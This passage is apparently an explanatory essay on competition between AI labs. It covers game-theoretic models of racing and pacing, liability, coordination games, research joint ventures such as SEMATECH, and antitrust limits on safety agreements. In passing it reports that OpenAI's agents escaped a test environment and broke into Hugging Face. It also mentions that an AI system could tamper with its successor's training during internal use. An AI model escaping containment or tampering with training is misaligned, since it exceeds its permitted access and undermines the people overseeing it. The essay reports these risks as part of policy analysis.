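These models may exaggerate the danger because customers also pay for reliability. A company that depends on an AI coding agent will leave a lab whose agent keeps deleting its files, so the lab has a commercial reason to test the agent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this for accidents that harm a product's own buyers, who can switch to a competitor. The market gives much weaker protection to people who never bought the product. A lab whose model helps someone attack a power grid may still have satisfied customers. Buyers also need to see a difference in safety before they can pay for it, and that difference is easier to see when failures are small and frequent than when they are large and rare.

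Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it causes outsiders. In the example with five firms, if the firm that causes a disaster loses an extra $100 billion, the chance of disaster falls from 28% to 17%. If every firm loses an extra $100 billion instead, the chance falls only to 20%, because a firm's own care can't protect it from a disaster that a rival causes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a shared loss has no deterrent effect. A firm suffers the same loss whoever deploys first, so the loss doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. A shared loss does reduce the risk in the five-firm example because each firm can make a disaster less likely by spending more on safety.

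Liability works only if the firm can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the damages it might owe exceed its assets, because damages beyond that point give it no further reason to be careful. If a disaster would already bankrupt the firm, no one could collect the extra $100 billion in the example. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes making labs insure against catastrophes so that an insurer has a reason to check their precautions. Even when firms can pay, liability may not stop a race. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms that pay for the harm their models cause may still release them too early.

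### What if safety work also makes models better?

Speed and safety don't always compete for resources. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, objects that a team needs some safety for its AI to be effective in the real world. For instance, training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control.

Even a modest overlap between work on safety and work on speed can make disaster much less likely. In the example with five firms, suppose each dollar spent on safety also adds a quarter as much speed as a dollar spent on speed. The firms then spend 33% of their resources purely on speed instead of 56%, and the chance of disaster falls from 28% to 17%.

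The overlap protects only safety work that also helps a lab win. A lab has little commercial reason to test for rare failures that customers will probably never see, and it may keep cutting those tests however much it spends on reliability. Trout adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to rivals, so each lab may leave it to the others. Sharing the results would still make everyone safer, since a lab also suffers from its rivals' disasters.

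### Should a careful lab hurry?

A careful lab may argue that it has to race because otherwise a careless one will win. Suppose the careless lab has a 40% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If the careful lab goes slowly, it has a 25% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If it hurries, those chances rise to 50% and 15%. The overall chance of disaster is about 31% if the careful lab goes slowly and about 28% if it hurries.

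That argument assumes the careless lab won't react. If it responds to the pressure by cutting more corners, and then wins five times out of eight with a 50% risk of disaster when it does, the overall chance of disaster rises to 37%. If the careful lab goes slowly and the careless lab relaxes a little, winning two times out of three with a 20% risk, the overall chance falls to 15%.

Hurrying therefore makes sense for a careful lab only if its rival is already going as fast as it can and is much more dangerous than the careful lab would be in a hurry. Otherwise the rival's response matters more than the careful lab's own risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm can convincingly commit to safety, and the players in the experiment were less likely to play unsafe after their rival had played safe. But a lab that promises to be careful has to convince its rivals,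 who can't see most of what it does.

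## Can rival labs slow down together without being forced to?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. They asked the US government to support an international framework for pacing because competitive pressure stops any one lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a promise to slow down won't hold unless someone enforces it. But the race can be a different game if a disaster would end every firm's profits.

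### Why a shared disaster changes the game

Suppose two equally advanced labs each expect future profits of $10 billion if both stop developing. A lab that advances alone takes customers from its rival, so it earns $14 billion and the rival earns $7 billion. If both advance, neither gains customers, and development costs reduce each lab's profits to $9 billion.

| No risk of disaster | Rival stops | Rival advances |
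|---|---|---|
| **Lab stops** | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| **Lab advances** | $14 billion | $9 billion |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing pays better whatever the rival does, although both labs would be better off if both stopped.

Now suppose any further advance has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both labs' profits. The danger comes from the most advanced model, so the chance is the same whether one lab advances or both do. Unless both labs stop, each lab's expected profit is therefore 60% of what it was without this risk.

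| 40% risk of disaster | Rival stops | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab stops** | $10.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| **Lab advances** | $8.4 billion | $5.4 billion |

A lab now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival stops or advances. Economists call this a coordination game. It has two equilibria, and both labs prefer the one in which they stop. They can reach it without being forced if each is confident enough that the other will stop. With these numbers, a lab should stop if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that its rival will. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the risk of disaster passes about 29%, because a 71% chance of $14 billion is worth no more than a certain $10 billion.

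Some lab leaders talk as if they were in a coordination game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes coordination hard.

### When firms can see each other stop

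In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The disaster rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and drops to zero once both have stopped. Both firms keep earning from what they have built.

Advancing a little further raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. With its rival's technology held fixed, a firm therefore gains from continuing as long as

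yearly growth in its profits from advancing > yearly disaster rate

Suppose advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year. The disaster rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year, so it reaches 0.5 after about two years and four months. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past that point, because either can end the race by stopping. A firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too, since the danger now outweighs the rival's gain from continuing alone.

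In general, this point is only an upper limit, and the lower limit is where a firm with no serious rival would stop. In this example, the two limits are the same. The upper limit is higher when profits depend more on being ahead.

By the time the firms stop at the limit, they have still run a 44% risk of disaster. If they could commit to a joint plan, they would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.25, after about 16 months and a 19% risk. Without such a plan, they go further because each ignores the profits its progress takes from the other.

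### When news travels slowly

If a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice right away, then for a while the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant disaster rate of 1 a year, which is high enough that both firms should stop immediately. The table uses their formulas with an interest rate of 10% and the same effects on profits as before. Values are in years of current profit.

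| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after one year on average | 4.7 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after 15 years on average | 1.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops first, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

If news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, stopping first is worth less than racing, so it becomes an equilibrium for labs to race until disaster strikes. The limit is this long because the race is so dangerous. At a lower disaster rate of 0.6, it is seven years.

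Faster news rules out an endless race in this example, but each firm would still rather stop second, so that it can advance while its rival stands still. Both may therefore keep racing past the point where they should have stopped. When news is fast, the average delay in stopping is at most roughly proportional to the time the news takes to arrive, because a firm can't gain much from a head start of only a few weeks.

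### When firms doubt each other

Those results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. The table shows what happens in the same example when a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger, and news takes two years on average to arrive.

| Chance that a rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together or race until disaster |
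| Above 17% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever once trust is well above 17% |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop at an agreed time but won't stop first. Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to keep racing. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

The thresholds are low because racing in this example usually ends in disaster within about a year, so a firm has little to lose by trusting its rival to slow down too. Firms need more trust in each other when the technology is less dangerous. At a disaster rate of 0.6, they always race unless the chance that a rival is rational is at least 38%.

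Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can prevent firms from slowing down together. If the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%, firms can stop together when this news takes more than about two years and four months to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and two years and four months, they always race, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, they can cooperate again, because the news arrives soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be harmful if labs trust each other very little.

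The model also assumes that the danger ends when firms stop. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping protects firms only from further increases in risk. Firms that already face a high risk then have less future profit to protect (Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose"), so they may race for longer.

### When firms can pause and resume

Real labs can restart development after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each firm can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the leading model is at or below the threshold. Once the model is above it, both firms are in danger until the threshold catches up, even if they pause.

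The paper compares racing at top speed with a pacing strategy. Under this strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader chooses when to wait for it. Firms that are level pause until safety catches up and then advance at the same speed as safety, unless they are already too far above the threshold.

Suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%. Safety advances at 60% of top speed, and the disaster rate is constant above the threshold. A firm that races outpaces safety by 40% of top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow by an extra 0.4 × (10% − 5%), or 2% a year. If only one races, its profits grow by an extra 0.4 × 10%, or 4% a year.

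| Disaster rate above the threshold | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| 2% to 4% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 4% a year | Pacing only |

Below 2%, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, even after allowing for the risk. Between 2% and 4%, both would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if its rival always races. Above 4%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, because the leader's own model determines the danger until the rival catches up.

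Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%, because racing would have less of an advantage over pacing. A higher disaster rate also favors pacing, and greater patience can too.

Evenly matched firms can also hold each other to an agreed pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. This works if both prefer the agreed pace to racing, but not when the disaster rate is low. At 1.9% a year, which means a 17% chance of disaster over a decade, both firms would still race because they consider only their own profits. They may also race if models are already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

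### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI labs often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model. A firm can then race in secret. By the time its rival responds, the firm has built a lead that the rival can't erase, and it profits from that lead until a disaster occurs.

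In the example, pacing at a disaster rate of 3% a year can be sustained with a disclosure delay of up to about nine years. At 2.2%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is 18 months. If profits, interest and disaster rates were all ten times higher, as they might be in a faster-moving industry, these limits would fall to 11 months and two months. At disaster rates above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained with any delay. But racing is also an equilibrium whatever the delay, so faster disclosure makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

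The model assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and poses no danger until it is deployed. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because labs use unreleased systems to speed up their own research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a system tampers with its successor's training.

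### How much would a common rule slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the gap between racing and a common rule. It models three labs over the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing to devote to making its AI more capable. A larger share brings the labs to the end of this period sooner but leaves less time for safety research.

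| | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The paper measures a lab's reluctance to wait by how much safer one more month must make the industry before the lab accepts it. For a racing lab this hurdle is 8.3% a month, meaning that the month must cut the disaster rate, added up over the whole period, by 0.083. At full speed, that would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Three amounts make up the hurdle:

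- **0.25%** because profits come a month later.
- **0.50%** because a lab that delays alone slows only one of the three labs. It gets a third of the safety benefit of a joint delay, so that benefit must be three times as large to make up for the later profits.
- **7.5%** because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize.

Under a common rule only the 0.25% remains, because all the labs wait together and nobody loses ground.

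These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capability research, then sets the advantage of arriving early high enough to make them choose that share, so the racing speed isn't a prediction either. The 7.5% is the part the other two amounts don't explain.

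The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for the prize is also uncertain. If the prize no longer rewarded speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop that a common rule achieves. But if each lab first took full account of the danger its own research adds, that change alone would cut the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterward would account for only 39% of the total drop. The two forces multiply each other, so neither order gives the true share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share would be 69% if it were removed first and 20% if it were removed second.

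### What can one lab do alone?

If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as a common rule would produce. In this model, one lab's restraint therefore helps, but much less than joint action would.

A voluntary agreement on the common rule wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about voluntary pacing mainly because the firms in their model can respond to each other. Labs that choose a research share only once can't punish a rival for breaking an agreement.

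Publishing research could replace a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger at every lab. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that labs would then choose to slow down to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs could publish late or keep some results private, which would restore some of the competition. Published results would also help foreign rivals. Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it can reveal a lab's progress without revealing its methods.

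### Anthropic's conditional promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to stop training if a model reached certain capabilities and the company couldn't be sure it was safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive similarly told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

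In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, government action had been slow, and no company could meet some of the planned security standards alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company did not lower its existing protections.

The three-lab model supports the claim that pausing alone achieves much less than pausing together. It can't be used to test the stronger claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because all its labs are equally careful.

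Anthropic's new policy replaces the old promise with two conditional ones. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary.

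This is close to a coordination game, where a firm holds back if others do. But neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to race is probably strongest. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs could get some of that information from outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Amodei had argued in a September essay that giving evaluators this kind of access was the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies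 pledged to use independent outside auditors or evaluators, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Evaluators who work inside a lab can see models months earlier. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example of an evaluator that could help rivals learn of a lab's progress sooner.

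The terms of access have improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier arrangement, they saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

But evaluators still can't tell rivals everything they see. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Monitoring by rivals is difficult because details that prove how fast a lab is moving may also show others how to catch up. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting only whether a lab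 had kept to an agreed pace, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should rely on METR in this way because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Staffing and independence matter a great deal if OpenAI or Google is to slow down based on what METR says. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement may matter less, because rivals would notice if it did so and could respond.

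METR's reports mainly assess risk, and they don't certify to competitors that Anthropic is keeping to an agreed pace. Evaluators with inside access at several labs could help those labs trust each other, but that may not be enough if the labs all expect an unmonitored lab, perhaps in China, to keep racing.

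## When does joint research beat rivalry?

Labs that can't agree to slow down might still agree to do some of their safety research together. In a research joint venture, competitors share research costs, results or both while still competing in sales. Such a venture can save firms from repeating each other's work, but it can also let them agree to do less research. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much one firm's research would help its rivals without the venture.

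### When half the benefit leaks

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that make the same product. Each firm chooses how much research to do to lower its production cost, and then how much to sell. A fixed share of each saving leaks to the other firm. If the firms set their research budgets together but still compete in sales, they do more research than they would separately when more than half of each saving leaks, and less when less than half does.

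To see why, suppose the price is $120 minus $1 for every million units the two firms sell in total, and each unit costs $60 to make. A firm must spend x² million dollars to cut its own unit cost by x dollars. When one firm's unit cost falls by $1, it sells more and its rival sells 0.33 million fewer units. If 20% of the saving leaks to the rival, the rival's own unit cost falls by 20 cents and it wins back 0.13 million units. If 80% leaks, the rival wins back 0.53 million units, so it sells more than it did before. At 50%, the rival's sales don't change.

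A firm acting alone ignores this effect on its rival, while firms that decide together take it into account. If s is the share that leaks, each firm's cost cut is

chosen separately: 60 × (2 − s) ÷ (9 − (2 − s) × (1 + s))

chosen together: 60 × (1 + s) ÷ (9 − (1 + s)²)

| Share that leaks | Research budgets | Research spending per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Separate | $249 million | $67.37 | $443 million |
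| 20% | Joint | $91 million | $72.38 | $476 million |
| 80% | Separate | $111 million | $67.37 | $582 million |
| 80% | Joint | $352 million | $57.50 | $625 million |

Cooperation raises the product's price by $5 in the first case and lowers it by almost $10 in the second. The firms earn more in both cases, so their enthusiasm for a venture doesn't show whether customers will benefit.

If the firms also agreed on how much to sell, research in the 80% case would rise further, to $515 million each. But the price would be $69.58, higher than if they hadn't cooperated at all. In this model, firms always do less research than would be best for society, whether they cooperate or not. A short correction under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), fixed a reversed inequality in the original and concluded that when no more than 40% leaks, full rivalry comes closest to the best amount of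 research for society.

The threshold of one half is specific to this model. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) gives the more general rule that joint decisions increase research if one firm's research helps its partners on balance. This can happen even without leakage if the partners' products complement each other, like a chip and the software that runs on it. If the products are close substitutes and patents are strong, joint decisions usually reduce research.

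### Joint budgets and pooled results

So far the share that leaks has been fixed, but a venture can raise it by pooling its members' results. In 1992 Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang treated pooling results and setting budgets jointly as separate decisions. *Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) turns the 1992 model into a game for two sellers. Each unit costs 25 to make and sells for 40 minus the total number sold. Without pooling, a seller that spends x on research cuts its own unit cost by the square root of x, and nothing leaks to the other seller. If they pool their results, each seller's unit cost falls by the square root of their combined spending.

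| What the firms share | Research spending per firm | Cut in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 23.0 |
| Budget decisions only | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Results only | 1.8 | 1.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Both | 9.2 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 32.1 |

Firms that only set budgets jointly do less research because they no longer try to take each other's customers. Firms that only pool results do even less, since neither can get ahead and each would rather the other paid. Firms that do both cut costs as much as full rivals do while spending half as much on research.

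If half of each firm's spending benefited its rival even without a venture, rivals acting separately would cut their costs by only 3.0 and charge 28.0. Sharing results and coordinating investment would then be better for customers too. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) summarizes the earlier result that firms charge lower prices and earn higher profits when they fully share results and coordinate investment than when they do only one or neither.

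### Free riding and later competition

Pooling results invites free riding because a firm that spends another dollar on research pays all of it but gets only part of the benefit. One remedy is to share costs as well. If each seller in the classroom game had to pay half of the other's research bill, each would choose to spend 9.2 without any agreement on budgets. *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) studies agreements in which firms decide how to share costs and results before the work starts. It finds that letting members use each other's patents for free makes research more efficient but lowers innovation.

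Competition in sales can also undermine joint research. If two firms sell identical products and compete only on price, any cost saving they share goes entirely to their customers, so neither has a reason to pay for the research. Katz therefore found that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in sales is weak and the work is basic research. They are also more likely to do so if results would leak without an agreement and members can share them fully.

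Katz and Ordover describe several ways that partners might try to weaken that competition themselves. A venture could charge its members a fee for every unit they sell, which would raise their costs and so their prices. It could also make the final product itself, or give members an occasion to share information about costs and demand or to discuss prices. Higher profits might restore some of the motive for research, but customers would pay higher prices.

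### What SEMATECH changed

In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, AMD and IBM, were losing ground to Japanese producers and formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing. The US government paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. To limit free riding, each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a $1 million minimum and a $15 million maximum. At first, companies that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year.

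In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH members and other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for each company's age, its past spending and lasting differences between companies. Membership lowered research spending, including contributions to SEMATECH, by about 1.4% of sales, or about $300 million a year for the members in their data. Members' average ratio of research spending to sales still rose after SEMATECH began, from 10.5% to 11.4%, but non-members' ratio rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

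Irwin and Klenow reasoned that SEMATECH would have raised its members' spending, by at most 1% of sales, if it committed them to research that helps the whole industry, but lowered it if it kept them from duplicating work. They concluded that members had mostly saved on duplication. This fits Intel's estimate that it had gained $200 million to $300 million from better production for about $17 million a year.

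A less favorable explanation is that SEMATECH's members tried less hard, like the sellers in the table above who only pool results. The members were free to do their own research, but so are those sellers. Lower spending and higher profits fit either explanation. Knowing whether members learned as much as before would distinguish the two explanations, but Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates are too imprecise to show that.

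The fall in spending is uncertain. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment of the consortium, calls it small and only marginally significant. That is a little harsh, because seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight estimates are more than twice their standard error. A more serious weakness is that their data covered only six of the fourteen members. Non-members may also have raised their spending because they were shut out of SEMATECH, in which case comparing members with them exaggerates the saving.

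### Why some Japanese consortia did better

Japan's government sponsored many consortia, so researchers can compare good ones with bad ones. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 that started between 1980 and 1992. They compared the number of patents each member had in its consortium's technologies, before, during and after the project, with the number held by similar companies that hadn't joined. In the strictest comparison, membership raised patenting by about 5%.

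Companies often belonged to several consortia, so Branstetter and Sakakibara could also compare the same company's results in different ones. Three features mattered:

- **Similar technology.** Members patented more when their partners worked in similar fields and so had more to learn from each other. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity went with about 14% more American patents.
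- **Different products.** Members patented less when they sold in the same markets as their partners. A similar increase in overlap went with about 8% fewer patents, but this result disappeared in the stricter tests.
- **Basic research.** Consortia did better the more basic their research was, according to a survey of the companies' research managers. This result rests on a much smaller sample.

Neither the size of a consortium's budget nor central management made much difference. These findings match Katz's conditions quite well, though patents don't measure whether customers benefited.

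Members may also have held results back. Many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research, and members' patenting rose markedly at about the time the typical project ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies delayed filing to keep the patents for themselves. Any venture that pools results has this problem, because partners can check each other's spending more easily than they can tell whether someone is withholding an idea.

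*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participation in consortia raised both companies' research spending and their research productivity. At SEMATECH, by contrast, members' research spending fell. One possible reason is that Japanese officials often brought together companies that weren't direct rivals, whereas SEMATECH's members sold competing chips. This is only a guess, because the two countries' programs differed in many other ways.

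### Which safety research should labs share?

Suppose three labs could all use a new test for dangerous capabilities. It would cost $30 million to develop and save each lab $20 million by preventing accidents, but it would win no customers. No lab would develop it alone, but if the three split the cost, they would gain $30 million in total.

Suppose one of three competing labs could spend $30 million on a new training method that would earn it $50 million, $40 million of which would come from the other two labs. The lab would develop the method on its own, but a joint venture of all three would drop it because their combined earnings would rise by only $10 million. If customers would gain more than $20 million from the method, dropping it would leave society worse off.

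Safety research is often closer to the first case. One lab's safety research can help rivals even if they never learn of it, because a disaster at that lab could end every lab's profits. The table applies the same two tests to five kinds of research: whether a finding helps rivals and whether it wins customers. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured how much of this work leaks to rivals.

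| Type of research | Does it help rivals? | Does it win customers? | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes | Rarely | Share costs and results |
| Incident reports | Yes | No, and they may lose some | Share results |
| Jailbreak defenses | Partly | Yes | Share attacks, compete on defenses |
| Interpretability tools | Yes, if the method is general | Sometimes | Share the basic work |
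| Training methods | Only if they leak | Yes | Compete |

Evaluation methods are the clearest case for a joint venture. A good test works on any lab's model, and it is more useful when several labs use it because their results can be compared. However, developers can also use tests of a model's abilities to see what to improve.

Sharing an incident report requires no extra research spending, because the lab has already learned from the accident. Other labs could use the report to check their own systems, for example after the accident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. But the lab that reports an accident may suffer embarrassment, lawsuits and lost sales. Sharing research costs won't remove these risks, so labs would need a rule that all of them report, or a way to report in confidence.

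A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Businesses will pay for a model that resists jailbreaks, so labs already have a reason to compete on defenses. If they agreed on a common budget for this work, they might well spend less. The case for cooperation is stronger for sharing news of attacks, because the same prompt may work on several labs' models and passing on a warning takes almost no effort.

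Interpretability tools help researchers understand what happens inside a model. In their 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to leak to competitors more than specific, applied development, which suggests that labs should share basic interpretability methods. The case for sharing is weaker if a lab can use the tools to find and fix the cause of its model's failures at a paying customer's task.

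Training methods are a lab's main commercial advantage, even when they also improve safety, so competition already gives labs a strong motive to research them. If departing staff quickly take these methods to rivals, each lab has less reason to develop them alone. Joint funding could then increase the research, but it might also speed up the race.

### What the models leave out

In AI, more research and wider sharing are not always good for society, though economists who model joint research usually assume they are. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon would help safety teams, but it would also help the next attacker. Labs could share such findings within a small group, but every new member makes a leak more likely. Supporters of pacing also want labs to agree to do less capability research if AI is advancing too fast for safety, even though such an agreement would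 look like a failure in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

In the two-firm models, both firms belong to the venture. Katz and Ordover note that firms trying to slow technological progress would want the broadest possible membership. Members of a safety venture have another reason to include every lab. SEMATECH could discourage free riding by making outsiders wait for new equipment, but a lab that has to wait for a safety method may cause a disaster that hurts the members too. If the venture gives its findings away instead, each lab has less reason to join. In the $30 million test example, a lab that stayed out while the other two paid would gain $20 million instead of $10 million.

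Companies that cooperate on safety could also begin to cooperate on prices. In 1993, the United States gave members of price-fixing cartels a stronger incentive to confess. Sovinsky, an economist at the University of Mannheim, found that the probability of joining a research venture then fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers and by 34% among telecommunications firms. The change gave companies that wanted only to do research little reason to stay out, so the drop suggests that some ventures had been helping their members collude, though it doesn't show how many.

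Goeree and Hinloopen saw hints of the same thing when they ran their game at a summer school. Sellers who pooled results invested significantly more when they could also agree on budgets. But in some markets they also seemed to be agreeing on how much to sell, although the evidence for this was weak. Most of the players were officials from the Dutch competition authority, the telecom regulator and the economics ministry.

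Labs that test their models together would also learn roughly when each plans to release its next model. They could use that knowledge to give each other time to fix a dangerous flaw, or to delay a cheaper model that would have forced them all to cut prices.

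## How can AI firms cooperate on safety under competition law?

Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices or output, and a joint safety program can come close to such an agreement. The legal risk depends on whether labs agree to pool research, adopt common safety standards or slow development.

### Three kinds of agreement

Labs that pool research usually remain free to sell what they like. Pooling is unlikely to reduce the amount of research when the work doesn't help a lab win customers, as with a shared test for dangerous capabilities.

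A common standard sets a minimum that every lab has to meet. It can stop labs from competing by cutting safety, but it can also burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose meeting a standard costs any company $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's estimated revenue of $60 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $200 million.

An agreement to develop more slowly limits what labs offer their customers. Competition law treats this kind of agreement most severely, even though it is the kind best supported by the models of shared disaster. In the earlier example of two labs, each expected $10 billion if both stopped. If both advanced, each expected $9 billion with no risk of disaster, or $5.4 billion with a 40% risk. Suppose also that customers would gain $8 billion from the better AI models, after paying for them, and that a disaster would cost outsiders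 $50 billion. The table shows what changes if both labs agree to stop instead of advancing.

| | No risk of disaster | 40% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Two labs' profits** | +$2.0 billion | +$9.2 billion |
| **Customers' benefits** | −$8.0 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| **Outsiders' expected losses avoided** | $0 | +$20.0 billion |
| **Total** | −$6.0 billion | +$24.4 billion |

The labs gain in both cases, so their support for an agreement doesn't show that it makes anyone safer. With these numbers, society gains only if the risk is above about 8%. At a 5% risk, the labs would gain $2.9 billion from stopping, while society as a whole would lose $2.2 billion.

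### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court won't consider any justification for them.

A coordinated pause could be automatically illegal because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, argues Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves:

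- **Each lab decides for itself.** This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- **Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.
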